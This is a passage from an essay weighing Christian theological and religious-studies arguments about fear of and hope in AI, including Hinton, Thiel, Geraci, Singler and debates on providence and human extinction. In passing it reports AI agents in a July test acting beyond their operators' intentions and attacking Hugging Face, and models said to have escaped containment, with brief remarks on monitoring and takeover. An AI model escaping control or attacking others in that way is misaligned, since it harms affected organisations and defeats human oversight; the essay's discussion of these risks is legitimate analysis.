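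Christopher Watkin, a fellow at The Gospel Coalition's Keller Center, gives better evidence of that sacrifice. He told a Gospel Coalition interviewer about people who spend eight to ten hours a day, for very little pay, labelling images of torture and child abuse so that AI systems won't produce them. We can be concerned about those workers without deciding whether anyone's fear of extinction is sincere. When the interviewer asked whether the utopian talk was just hype for investors, Watkin said it was equally naive to think that none of it was or that all of it was, because the Bible shows humans to be "stubborn idol manufacturers" who will worship something.

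### Blessed Motherbot

Around August 2025, Hinton told an audience that AI would try to stay alive and gain control, and that "we'll be toast" unless we build "maternal instincts" into it so that it cares about us. *Hail AI, full of grace! Catholic thoughts on Blessed Motherbot* (Hurd, 2025) makes the charge humorously, combining Hinton's proposal with Amodei's essay about "machines of loving grace" that would double lifespans and defeat poverty to create a mechanical Virgin Mary.

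Hurd suggests in the National Catholic Reporter that the greatest threat may be "that more and more people will treat AI as godlike", rather than that anyone will build a godlike AI. The evidence concerns people who use chatbots rather than people who make forecasts about AI. After long conversations with chatbots, some people have come to believe that they are prophets, and one such case ended in an armed stand-off with police. At least five chatbots offer conversations with Jesus, and one of these describes itself as the Son of God.

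Hurd's joke about Hinton has a serious point. By Luther's test of where frightened people run for help, Hinton's fear isn't idolatrous, but his remedy might be. If maternal instincts are a safety feature, like brakes, there is nothing religious about them. But if Hinton means that we should count on a superior being to look after us once we can't look after ourselves, he is asking for something much closer to what people ask of Mary, or of God. His proposal is probably the best case for treating fear of AI and hope in it together, because his fear leads directly to his hope.

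Hurd is less convincing on the size of the danger. Hurd calls Hinton and Amodei "hypemasters" and contrasts them with the many people who insisted in October 2025 that AI models wouldn't get any more capable. The models have become far more capable since. Hurd also called godlike AI "just a hypothetical threat". It is still hypothetical, but AI agents that weren't godlike attacked Hugging Face nine months later.

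Hurd, McGrath and the American pastor Doug Wilson all rank idolatry above the danger from the machines themselves. Wilson's *AI-dolatry* starts from the psalm about idols that have mouths and cannot speak. On his podcast, Blog & Mablog, he says that AI "has no scruples about role-playing as the Most High God", and he treats the economic worries of "professional worriers" as secondary. A Christian can consistently hold that worshipping a machine would be worse than being killed by one, because Christians believe that death is not the end and that idolatry endangers the soul. But that ranking is not evidence about how likely a machine is to kill anyone, and the lesser evil could still be very large.

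### Handing over judgment

Safahi comes closer than most to blaming fear and hope equally. He quotes Paul's second letter to Timothy, in which God gives us a spirit not of fear but of "power, love, and self-control." By self-control Safahi means keeping some control over a decision when something faster could make it for us.

Safahi thinks people are already giving up oversight of AI. They send out reports nobody has checked, or let a recommendation become a decision because questioning it feels slow. If the same habit spreads to power grids, weapons and courtrooms, the failures will be much larger. He advises that a person should answer for every loan, diagnosis or hiring decision, and that organisations should budget for checking, because AI produces work quickly but verifying it still takes effort. He sells AI to churches, so he has a commercial reason to prefer a position between panic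 and praise. He also knows from experience that a tool he relies on will do exactly what he asked "in exactly the wrong place" as soon as he stops watching.

This argument avoids the main difficulty with the two-sided charge because it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI is all-powerful; people can hand their judgment even to a satnav. But for the same reason it has little to do with idolatry, at least among the fearful. A leader who freezes is at fault for losing his nerve, but he isn't worshipping anything. And many frightened people ask for the same increase in checking and human control that Safahi recommends.

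Pearls and Irritations' *Trembling before the religion of AI* tries to supply the religious link by comparing the medieval believer, who surrendered meaning to divine order, with the modern rationalist, who surrenders truth to algorithms. It argues that trust and fear grow together, because the more powerful the tools become, the more we suspect that they won't need us. That seems psychologically plausible, but Christians can't adopt the argument as it stands, because it treats relying on any outside authority as the mistake, and Christians think we ought to rely on God.

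The Gospel Coalition essay that sorts forecasters into doomers, boomers and scoffers gives a better reason for keeping decisions in human hands. It makes much the same argument as a lecture by Watkin, which Calvin Theological Seminary's *Christopher Watkin and AI* (2025) summarises. If a language model behaves badly, its makers can retrain it, but they can't punish it, because it has no interests they could deprive it of. A human examiner who gives a student the wrong mark has to answer for it, and many of the writer's students would prefer a human examiner even if a machine were more accurate. The essay therefore supports Safahi's rule without mentioning fear.

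It never calls fear idolatrous. It says that society is still deciding whether to relate to AI as a tool, a servant, an intimate partner or a god, and it recommends facing the future with "poise, hope, and realism". It also compares Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction with a man's lifetime risk of sudden cardiac arrest, which makes the fear look sensible.

### Who gets the blame

The theologian Ted Peters, an emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, brings the charge against hope and takes the fear seriously. In *Technological Salvation?*, Peters (2025) takes up Becker's attack on the belief that technology will rescue us from every threat. Peters argues that war, inequality and global warming are moral and political problems, and that neither human nor artificial intelligence can cure "moral disease". People who trust technology to cure it have put their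 faith in something finite. Peters quotes Calvin's description of human nature as "a perpetual factory of idols", and a Pentecostal pastor, Barbara Reynolds, who fears that AI will become a "techno-messiah".

Yet Peters also says that our ethical task is to keep AI aligned with human values, which is what many people who fear extinction work on. In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), he lists two dangers: that superintelligence will make humanity extinct, and that bad actors will use AI to dominate the world. A brief from CTNS, the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley, quotes the theologian William Grassie, who calls the movement that awaits the Singularity (the moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours) "a kind of secular religion". But the brief also says that an AI takeover, which sounded like fantasy three decades ago, now looks realistic to experts.

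In *The New Babel*, Hawkins (2026) sides with people who are anxious about AI. Hawkins writes that AI is turning into an eschatology in which limits are enemies and doubting progress is heresy. Hawkins also says that technology elites dismiss public anxiety as ignorance, when ordinary people "may be perceiving something real".

Other religious scholars address the subject less directly. Noreen Herzfeld, who has advanced degrees in computer science and theology, asks in The UpWords Podcast's *AI, Theology, and What It Means to Be Human* (2026) why we are so driven to make AI in our own image, and urges churches to be cautious about using it in ministry. Peters has also debated Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Jewish studies. His account, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, warns of false messianism and asks whether people who look forward to a superior posthuman species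 are belittling their own, and whether relying on technology for salvation will "end badly". Muslim writers who bring the charge against both fear and hope are harder to find. Among Catholics, Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, reads the pope's encyclical as an answer to the secular apocalypses of AI culture, both hopeful and fearful.

| Writer | What carries the argument | What the writer condemns | View of the danger |
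|---|---|---|---|
| *Image and Artifact* | God's rule over history | Fear and hope alike | Makes no forecast |
| Elrod | The first commandment | Hope, though both extremes rest on faith | Reports the fears without judging them |
| Johnson | The people who profit | Both, as faith in technology | Prefers to discuss present harms |
| McGrath | The people in charge | Worship of AI | Thinks the real threat is human |
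| Hurd | Users who treat AI as a god | Mainly hope, though Hinton's fear gets mocked too | Hypothetical for now |
| Safahi | Surrender of judgment | Fear and hope alike | Serious, size unknown |
| Watkin | Our need to worship something | Hope | Sees real problems, and real benefits |
| Peters | Intelligence can't cure moral disease | Hope | Counts extinction as a danger |
| Hawkins | Tools that cease to be tools | Hope | Anxiety may be perceptive |

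Only three of these nine fully extend the charge of idolatry to fear, and they disagree about what is wrong with fearing AI. *Image and Artifact* treats the fear as misdirected reverence, Safahi as a loss of nerve, and Johnson as enthusiasm in disguise. A preacher can't simply combine the three accounts, because a person whose fear is really enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to be too terrified of it to act.

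### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal, has a different religious objection to talk of doom. He has lectured on the Antichrist, the figure whom many Christians expect to deceive and rule the world before Christ returns. Woodhouse's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* describes an interview in which Thiel put the core of the argument to the columnist Ross Douthat.

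Thiel begins by arguing that, apart from AI, technology has hardly advanced, which is why we don't have jet packs and flying cars. He blames this stagnation on doomsayers, who he says have persuaded people that science is leading to humanity's destruction. He thinks these critics want an authoritarian world government, whether they admit it or not, and that this makes them agents of the Antichrist.

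Thiel worries that fear of AI will lead people to give the state too much power, whereas the two-sided charge is that fear ascribes too much power to AI itself. His worry could be justified even if AI were as dangerous as the doomsayers think. His argument is closer in form to the complacency objection, since both are about what people will do if they believe a certain message. It also includes no criticism of the hopeful, and Elrod or Peters might well tell Thiel that his own faith in technological progress is idolatrous.

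Thiel's worry has some basis. A worldwide ban on certain kinds of computing would need intrusive inspections, and Christians who have read the Book of Revelation have reason to distrust a power that can decide who may buy and sell. But the claim that critics secretly want world government cannot be disproved, since a critic who denies it could be keeping the secret. Many proposals, including Amodei's, would also require much less. States have limited their nuclear weapons by treaty for decades without forming a world government.

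Peters wasn't writing about Thiel, but his position is in effect a theologian's reply. Peters thinks that preventing a third world war will take "concerted political cooperation", and that no technology can fix the climate without a global moral commitment. Thiel regards such cooperation as a temptation, while Peters sees it as a duty that technology can't perform for us. Peters also fears world domination, but by people who use AI rather than by people who restrain it. He seems more persuasive here, since AI surveillance would be extremely useful to anyone who wanted to rule the world. Thiel could still answer that an alliance strong enough to stop a determined government from building something would itself be a frightening concentration of power, and Peters doesn't say how we should limit it.

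### Is the real threat human?

McGrath, Johnson and Safahi all focus on the people around the machine rather than the machine itself, and Peters finds the same thought in the theologian Langdon Gilkey. Gilkey wrote in 1976 that the threat comes from disordered human desire, not from technology by itself, and that a technological and commercial culture has turned this desire into "a demonic and hardly controllable force". The July attack is a hard case for this view, because the agents did things the people running them had not intended.

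*Image and Artifact* is still right about guilt. It denies that a system's autonomy or opacity excuses its makers, and warns that blaming the machine "will be no defense before the judgment seat of Christ". Under a similar law in the Book of Exodus, if an owner has been warned that his ox gores people and fails to keep it in, he is guilty when it kills someone. The law still treats the ox as a threat, which is why the owner has to keep it in.

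The view is much weaker as an account of where the danger comes from. *Image and Artifact* says that "a tool does nothing of itself", and Safahi says that today's systems "do not want anything" and have only the goals that people give them. The first statement is misleading when applied to AI agents. Wyatt (2026) explains in *AI* that agents can send emails, make bookings and even create their own software. CARE adds that such systems could act in unexpected and dangerous ways, although they had no access to weapons when it was writing. Safahi's statement may be true if wanting requires consciousness. But *When Machines Become Messiahs*, an unsigned essay that is sceptical about the Singularity, accepts that OpenAI's models escaped containment, and points out that a model can pursue goals capably without being conscious. The harm to the company that the agents attacked was much the same whether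 or not they wanted anything.

A defender might reply that the causes were still human, since people set the test, decided how to score it, and built the inadequate safeguards. That is true, and it is a good reason to put pressure on companies, which can respond to law and public anger as a machine can't. But that doesn't show that better motives would be enough. Gilkey's diagnosis suggests that less greedy people would be in less danger, and they probably would be, since they would hurry less. But misalignment can result from an honest mistake, which even people with the best motives could make.

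McGrath says humans hold the keys, but that is true only as long as the controls on AI work. Safahi's remedy is to keep watching, and he can watch one tool at a time, but the people responsible for the July test had about 1,200 agents to watch. At that scale, other machines will have to do much of the watching, and somebody will have to decide how far to trust them.

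## What studies of AI talk as religion show

Elrod hears something theological in talk of both doom and paradise, and Grassie calls the wait for the Singularity a secular religion. Scholars have looked into such impressions for more than twenty years by reading futurists' books, attending their meetings and collecting thousands of online posts. They have found many resemblances to religion, but much more in the hopes for AI than in the fears.

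### Robots and the new creation

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular science books about robots with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the age. The ancient writers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same three themes in the robot books and called their forecasts "apocalyptic AI".

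*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) lists the ancient and modern texts it compares. The ancient ones include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 1 Enoch. The modern ones are chiefly four books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published between 1988 and 2005. Moravec and Kurzweil see the human body as what is wrong with the world, because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and then dies. They expect an upheaval, the Singularity, after which people will copy their minds into machines and live forever, simulate the dead so exactly that they count as resurrected, and spread out until the universe becomes one enormous thinking computer.

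This immortalist creed contains very little dread. Moravec thought hostile machines would hardly be a problem, because "antisocial software would sell poorly". AI does not quite take God's place in these books either. Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution to continue through technology whatever anyone does, and to guarantee a good outcome, so if they have an idol, it may be progress.

Geraci also looked at how much influence these ideas had. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a congressional report of 2007 discussed the Singularity. Geraci advertised a survey through a robotics website, and 30 percent of the hobbyists who answered had read at least one of the books. They were volunteers, though, and may not have believed what they read. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked,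 many people told him they had never discussed these ideas before. The apocalyptic story seems to have helped publicity and funding more than the building of robots. Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* also traces the story in Second Life, an online virtual world.

He says the religious ideas in these books shape public debate whether or not the books' forecasts are accurate. He doesn't claim that the resemblance refutes the forecasts.

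By 2019 the word "apocalypse" was causing some confusion. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) still defined apocalyptic AI by its hope of escaping the body. But they noted that most people use "apocalypse" for the end of the world, whether by divine action, nuclear war or environmental collapse, and that many now see AI as another possible cause. A critic who cites Geraci's research against people who fear extinction is therefore applying findings about people who hope to escape the body to a different group.

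### Hope and despair

One contributor to that symposium, the anthropologist Beth Singler, did study fearful people. Singler observed a hopeful group at a conference and a despairing group online, and argued that anxiety lay beneath both the hope and the despair.

The hopeful group met at a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, with around 60 people in the room. One speaker told them they had a strong ethical duty to use technology to abolish suffering. When Singler remarked in a discussion group that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like talk about a deity, they strongly denied it.

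The other group met on LessWrong, a web forum for people who want to reason better. In a 2016 survey, 84 percent of members who answered the question about religion held no religious views. In 2010, a member called Roko had suggested that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish anyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. The punishment might be eternal if the machine could simulate people who had died. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and banned the topic. Some members recognised Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent in case hell is real, and others said they had heard the same ideas at Sunday school.

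Roko's machine is the best example in this research of a fear that looks like worship. It judges people, punishes them, and can be appeased only by service. Anyone who gave money to build it, hoping to be spared, would have made a god of it by Luther's standard. But this fear is very different from the one that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. The kind of misaligned AI people usually worry about wouldn't care who had helped it, and the people who fear it want to restrain it rather than serve it.

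Singler took part in discussions at the conference and read the forum without posting. This is a good way to find out how people reason and what upsets them, but it can't measure how many people think like Roko. The distress Singler described also came from a single thought experiment, on a forum where members discussed many other arguments about AI.

### Counting religious words

For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) searched Twitter for the phrase in the title, found 181 tweets from between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. The most popular tweet came from a Twitter executive who had overheard a Lyft driver say that the day had been great because the algorithm had blessed him. Other people used the phrase when YouTube recommended their videos or Spotify played them something they liked.

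Singler counted 26 tweets, about one in seven, that had specifically religious elements, such as a reference to altars or an emoji of praying hands. Several were plainly jokes. Singler rightly replies that jokes and metaphors can still help a new belief spread, but doesn't claim that this one is spreading. A driver who is grateful for a run of good fares probably means that he was lucky. The algorithm has some power over his income, and he can't see how it works, so it isn't surprising that he talks about it as people used to talk about the weather.

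*Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger study, but it has a serious flaw. The researchers collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, including ones for futurists, philosophers and Christians. A language model extracted 7,857 short religious or spiritual claims from these, then merged similar claims step by step into 29 broad narratives. The researchers labelled the main narratives with parts of a religion, such as prophets, miracles and life after death. They conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI.

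They found the posts, however, by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "Church of AI". Such a search will find religious language even if it is rare, so it can't show how common it is. Some of the other search phrases were hardly religious. Under prayer and ritual, the team searched for "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", which would catch anyone who asks a chatbot for ordinary advice. Cheres and colleagues say that users' own religious language confirms that their framing arose naturally, but the team had searched specifically for users with such language.

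Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, avoided this problem by surveying people who had not been chosen for their views on religion. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked nearly 13,000 Americans, in monthly samples that matched the national population, to complete the sentence "AI is like". After removing answers that looked machine-written, they sorted 11,790 metaphors into 20 main groups, including "God", "tool", "brain" and "thief".

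The people who compared AI to a god tended to trust it and want to use it, while those who distrusted it were more likely to call it a thief. A metaphor that someone supplies on request is weak evidence of what they believe, and metaphors and related impressions together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in trust. Still, this is the best sample in the field, and its results fit the charge that hope in AI is idolatrous much better than the charge that fear of it is.

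Another limit of counting words is that the same word can express different beliefs. An article in National Catholic Reporter quotes Hinton saying of AI, "It really is godlike." Any count would record that as religious language. But Hinton doesn't think the outcome is fixed, so he presumably means that AI's power is very great, not unlimited.

### Does the story distort the forecasts?

Some writers go further than Geraci and treat the resemblance as a reason to doubt the warnings. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) finds six stages in most stories about the end of the world and matches each to the AI version: a spoiled world (our bodies are frail), a prophecy (superintelligence will free us from them), a time of trials (people lose their jobs), a threat to human survival (a misaligned system), a rescue (researchers solve the problem) and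 a utopia (an age of abundance). Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties".

These six stages fit too many things. Thelot's own example of a rescue without God is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, and asteroids do hit planets. The AI version also combines the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. Thelot says the catastrophe in these stories is inevitable and is needed to bring about paradise. Hardly anyone who fears extinction from AI thinks that, and safety researchers spend their careers trying to prevent the catastrophe.

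A better argument appeared in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, is a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 10 percent for AI and 0.1 percent for climate change. The author compares three groups who predict disaster:

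- **Some evangelicals** have announced the end of the world many times, and have always been wrong.
- **Climate scientists** have a good record. One review examined 17 climate models from 1970 to 2000 and found that all of them had correctly projected warming, and that 10 had got the amount about right.
- **AI researchers** have a record of promising too much. In the 1980s, for example, Japan put 850 million dollars into a celebrated AI project that ended in 1992 with little to show for it.

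The author argues that AI researchers also resemble the evangelicals in expecting a sudden break in history, whereas climate scientists extrapolate from a process we can already observe. Drawing on Geraci, the author attributes this expectation to religious stories the AI field has inherited, and concludes that Ord's 10 percent estimate is too high. The author still thinks AI is dangerous, mainly because companies are handing decisions to systems that pursue only profit.

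Of the two arguments here, the one about track records is fair, but it doesn't depend on religion, since we should discount a forecaster who keeps getting things wrong whatever the forecasts sound like. It is also much weaker now. A reader commented under the essay that AI had recently been advancing faster than forecasters expected, and the author agreed that this made the risk somewhat more credible. AI has advanced a great deal since that exchange.

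A forecast's resemblance to a religious apocalypse counts against it only if false forecasts have that resemblance more often than true ones do. Suppose that nine in ten false forecasts of human extinction sound apocalyptic, but only six in ten true ones do. These numbers are invented, and they are generous to the critics. Someone who gave extinction a 10 percent chance, before noticing that the forecast sounded religious, started with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by six-ninths, as Bayes' rule requires, gives 2 to 27, or about 7 percent, which is still a large risk of human extinction.

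The real adjustment is probably smaller. Almost any account of a danger to the whole species will describe a world in trouble and then an upheaval, because that is what such a danger would involve. Nuclear war fits this pattern well. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors found a peaceful world state. A critic at the time could have correctly pointed out that the plot followed the Book of Revelation. Atomic bombs were nonetheless built 31 years later, although no world state has followed.

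We have seen nuclear weapons explode, but nobody has seen an AI exterminate anyone, which is a good reason to be less sure about the danger from AI. That reason concerns physical evidence, which is what the argument ought to rest on, rather than the danger's resemblance to a religious story. The same applies to climate change. *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025) describes an attempt to find religious language on the websites of Dutch campaign groups, using fixed rules and language models. The amount of religious language on those websites does not affect the temperatures scientists measure.

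If an inherited story distorts forecasts, it might also make people too calm. In the books Geraci studied, the story ends in paradise. Moravec's confidence that nobody would buy hostile software looks like the kind of mistake such a story would encourage.

Christians have a further reason to be careful with this argument. A preacher who tells a congregation that AI warnings must be false because they sound like Revelation also gives them a reason to doubt Revelation. The Forum essay admits a distrust of anything that looks like a religious narrative, and adds that readers with other views of religion may disagree.

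### How bias would show itself

Bias is still possible, and researchers could test for it. The clearest sign would be forecasts that stay the same when the evidence changes. Amodei's September warning about a takeover of the internet covered twelve months. If September 2027 passes without a takeover and he repeats the warning with the same window and the same confidence, he will look like the preachers who keep moving the date. He might fairly answer that safeguards had worked, as Jonah's warning did, but he would have to show which safeguards and how. Another sign of bias would be forecasters raising their estimates after every alarming test and never lowering them after a reassuring one.

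Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future, and compare AI to movements that await the end of the age. The comparison is reasonable for a goal that nobody has defined, but it has less force against a dated forecast, such as Cotra's about a rogue deployment.

Another test would compare people who know the same facts but had different religious upbringings. About 30 percent of those who answered LessWrong's 2016 survey came from families without religious beliefs. If inherited religion inflates estimates of AI risk, they should give lower figures than members from religious homes who know as much about the technology. A similar test could compare countries. Geraci found that robots had a place in Japanese religion without any apocalypse, and that Shinto priests had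 held rituals to welcome them into factories. If Japanese engineers were much less worried than American ones with the same training, the case for bias would be stronger, although religion might not be the cause. Ali, in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, criticises Geraci for leaving out race, which could also affect what people fear.

### From resemblance to worship

The two-sided charge needs more than a resemblance to religion, because its second premise is that both camps credit AI with the power of God. Geraci can show by comparing texts that a futurist's book has the same plot as 4 Ezra, and his research on Congress can show that the plot had some influence. The tweets Singler studied show how people use religious words when a machine they don't understand affects their lives. These methods cannot show whether AI will kill anyone, which depends on what the systems can do and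 how well people control them. They also cannot show whether a person has made AI an ultimate concern, because a researcher would usually have to get to know that person to find out.

A few people, such as Anthony Levandowski and Giulio Prisco, talk about AI in openly religious terms and with hope. Cheres and colleagues recount that Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer, founded a short-lived church called Way of the Future in 2015 to promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Singler describes the Turing Church, whose co-founder Prisco expects humanity to build gods, become gods and raise the dead.

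## Whether trust in providence rules out catastrophe

For a believer, whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on whether God would let it happen. Some Christians are sure that God would not. Life, Hope & Truth's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* predicts that powerful people will bring humanity to the point of destroying itself, and that God will then step in. If God has guaranteed that he will, fear of extinction is a mistake even if it isn't idolatry, and the complacency objection has to be based on a danger short of extinction.

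### The biblical case against extinction

People who think God has ruled out human extinction can cite what he says after the Flood. He resolves never again to destroy every living creature, and says that seedtime and harvest will not cease while the earth remains (Genesis 8:21-22). He then promises Noah that no flood will cut off all flesh again (9:11). They can also cite Jesus's statement that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church (Matthew 16:18), and the Christian expectation that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, which implies that some people will still be alive when he does.

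In the Babylonian Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and stories, God's promise to Noah covers fire as well as water. When God gives the law at Sinai, the nations hear the noise and ask the seer Balaam whether another flood is coming. Balaam says God has sworn not to send one. They ask about a flood of fire, and he answers that God swore not to destroy all flesh. Genesis 8:21 supports Balaam's answer, since it doesn't mention water.

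The promise is harder to extend from what God does to what people do. In *The Genesis Flood and the Nuclear Holocaust*, an article of the 1980s, the British theologian Richard Bauckham argued that early peoples feared the violence of nature, and that God's promise answers this fear. God promises to hold back the waters, but not to stop human beings from destroying the earth, because that possibility "had not entered the horizon of Genesis 9". Bauckham still thinks the promise matters because it shows that God wants humanity to survive, so people who work for peace can trust that God is on their side. But in his view they cannot presume that God will prevent a nuclear war, since God may judge us simply by leaving us to the consequences of what we do.

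AI is hard to place in Bauckham's distinction. People build it, as they build bombs, but safety researchers fear a force that nobody controls, which is more like a flood. It probably belongs with the bombs, because the promise concerns the order of nature and AI is made by people. Someone who thinks the promise rules out catastrophe can reply that God promised a result, whatever the threat to it, and that a harvest needs people to bring it in. This is a fair reading of Genesis 8:22 and gives a reason for hope, but it is a rather weak basis for a guarantee.

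The saying about Hades is less helpful. Hades is the realm of the dead, and its gates keep the dead inside. Jesus may mean that the church will never die out, in which case some people will always be alive. He may also mean that death will not hold the church's members because God will raise them, which God could do even if every Christian on earth had died.

### A priest and a lapsed Catholic

The prophecy of Christ's return is the most difficult of these for anyone who thinks extinction possible, and it led to a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2022. Peter Wyg, a Catholic priest, had posted *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* there, which linked to his article *Called to Share the Father’s Love for Humanity’s Future*, written for a Catholic publication. The article argues that trust was the right attitude to the future of the species while no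 generation could do much about it, but that since 1945 we have been able to destroy ourselves, so trust now has to go together with responsibility. Wyg points out that Jesus first sent his disciples out with no purse or bag and later told them to take both.

Wyg also questions whether God has fixed the date of the end of the world. Many early Christian writers thought that prayer and repentance could hasten or delay it, and Tertullian, near the end of the second century, wrote of praying for delay. If the date depends partly on us, Wyg sees no reason to treat the end of the world as "history's safety net" and presume that Christ would return just in time to save us from our own mistakes.

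A commenter who had grown up Catholic and left the faith replied that Christianity couldn't accommodate this. The creeds say that Christ will judge the living. Paul tells the Thessalonians that those "who are alive, who are left" will meet the Lord in the air. Humanity must therefore still exist when Christ comes, so a Christian who takes extinction seriously has given up a basic belief of the faith.

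Wyg answered that individuals can fail to live up to God's hope for their salvation in spite of providence, and that theologians have long lived with that tension. He proposed that humanity has a similar "species-level freedom-to fail". He added that people of profound faith still look both ways before they cross the street.

The commenter thought the loss of some individuals was different from the extinction of humanity. The Bible says that some individuals will be lost, so theologians have to explain how that fits with God's care. But it also says that Christ will find people alive when he returns, and it doesn't say that humanity may die out before then. Wyg's problem is therefore with scripture rather than with the philosophy of free will.

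The commenter seems to be right. Human freedom might explain why God would permit extinction, but not how Paul's prediction would then come true. Augustine allowed that "the living and the dead" in the creed might mean the righteous and the wicked. That reading would help Wyg with the creed, but not with Paul's phrase about those who are left. A Christian who takes Paul literally has a decent reason to think somebody will survive until the end.

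Other Christians don't connect human extinction with the end. John Austin Baker, then the Anglican bishop of Salisbury, argued in *Theology and Nuclear Weapons* (1983) that the End in the Bible is the end of the whole cosmos. He found it slightly megalomaniac to identify this with the ruin of one small planet's surface. In his view, God's promises of resurrection, judgment and eternal life would still hold if we killed ourselves. Baker doesn't say how Christ would judge the living if no one were left alive.

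Even a firm guarantee wouldn't make effort pointless. A different commenter told the lapsed Catholic that he had been absolutely certain he would finish his comment, but still had to write it. In the Book of Acts, Paul believes a promise of safety and also thinks the ship needs its crew. During a storm at sea, he announces that an angel has told him everyone on board will live. When the sailors try to slip away in the lifeboat, he warns the soldiers that they will die unless the sailors stay, and the soldiers cut the boat loose.

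### What a guarantee would leave open

Even if God has guaranteed that humanity will not die out, that guarantee does not rule out a catastrophe. One that killed 99.99 percent of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, about as many as live in San Francisco. God would have kept the promise, and there would still be living people for Christ to judge.

The promise to Noah may exclude near-extinction as well as extinction, since the Flood, which God promised never to repeat, left eight survivors. But the promise evidently doesn't exclude the near-destruction of the peoples of two continents. Disease, war and forced labour killed perhaps nine in ten of the people of the Americas in the century or so after 1492, and few Christians think that God broke the covenant with Noah by allowing this.

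Christians who read Revelation as a literal forecast expect still worse. In chapter 6, death is given power over a quarter of the earth, and in chapter 9, plagues kill a third of humanity. If the plagues kill a third of those who survive the first disaster, half of humanity dies, which today would be four billion people. The contributor to Christ and Pop Culture who didn't worry about AI because Christ would return first may not have had these chapters in mind. Some Christians expect God to remove the church from the earth before the worst begins, but their neighbours would still face it.

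The guarantee wouldn't exclude every existential risk either, since existential risks also include the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A few hundred thousand people whom an AI held captive could still be alive when Christ returns.

Believers also can't tell from a guarantee how God will carry it out. God might prevent an AI disaster, or might let it happen and save a remnant. In the story of Noah, God saved a remnant through a boat that Noah had to build. The Letter to the Hebrews praises him for building it "in holy fear", after a warning about things not yet seen. So a believer who is certain that humanity will survive should lower their estimate of the chance of extinction to zero, but needn't lower their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by nearly as much. Compelling Truth, which tells Christians not to fear AI because God is sovereign, concedes that great harm may lie in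 our future.

### Kaufman and the bomb

The American theologian Gordon Kaufman, who taught at Harvard, thought that belief in a sovereign God was part of the nuclear danger. He took up the subject in his presidential address to the American Academy of Religion, published as *Nuclear Eschatology and the Study of Religion* (1983), and developed it in lectures at Manchester that became a short book.

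According to a review by the physicist and theologian Ian Barbour (1986), Kaufman's *Theology for a Nuclear Age* describes two ways in which traditional Christians responded to nuclear weapons. Some thought that God was working out his purposes and that their country should arm itself for Armageddon, the final battle. Others thought that a sovereign God would never allow humanity to become extinct. Kaufman held that both attitudes undercut human responsibility. He argued that because we could now end our own history, we had to take full responsibility for preventing it, and that this meant questioning God's sovereignty and life after death. He proposed that "God" should stand for the physical, biological and historical processes that brought us into being and keep us alive.

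Some people did hold the attitudes Kaufman described. Around the time of a Church of England debate on nuclear weapons in February 1983, Baker received many letters from people who said God was in control. Some meant that God would miraculously prevent a nuclear war, others that if war came it would be God's will, and others that God would protect Britain if it disarmed. Baker remarked that from any of these standpoints there was "no need to lose sleep", whatever the politicians decided. People who write to a bishop about the bomb are not a representative sample, so we can't tell from their letters how often belief in divine control makes people passive.

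Barbour replied that Christians have often believed in both God's sovereignty and human responsibility. Calvinists, for example, held a very strong doctrine of sovereignty and were notably hard-working and active in society. The Hebrew prophets described national disasters as both God's judgment and the natural result of a nation's folly, and Barbour suggested we could see a nuclear war in both ways. He also thought a sense of God's transcendence can make people humbler about their technology.

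In *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* (2025), Thomas James, a Presbyterian pastor who has written a book on Kaufman, makes a deeper objection. Kaufman treats God's action and ours as shares of a fixed total, so that whatever God does leaves less for us to do. James cites the theologian Kathryn Tanner, who holds that God's action gives people the power to act. If Tanner is right, a person who prevents a catastrophe is not acting in God's place. James adds that people facing a calamity do better with calm than with constant alarm.

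Kaufman is persuasive about some believers, such as Baker's correspondents, but his remedy is too strong. A belief can make people careless and still be true, and the carelessness can often be cured without giving up the belief. Bauckham (1985), who thanks Kaufman in *Theology after Hiroshima* for help with the subject of providence, kept a God who makes promises but denied that any of them covers nuclear war. Kaufman's own later theology could also give people a reason not to worry about extinction. According to James, he came to identify God with a creativity that would go on producing value and beauty after humanity was gone.

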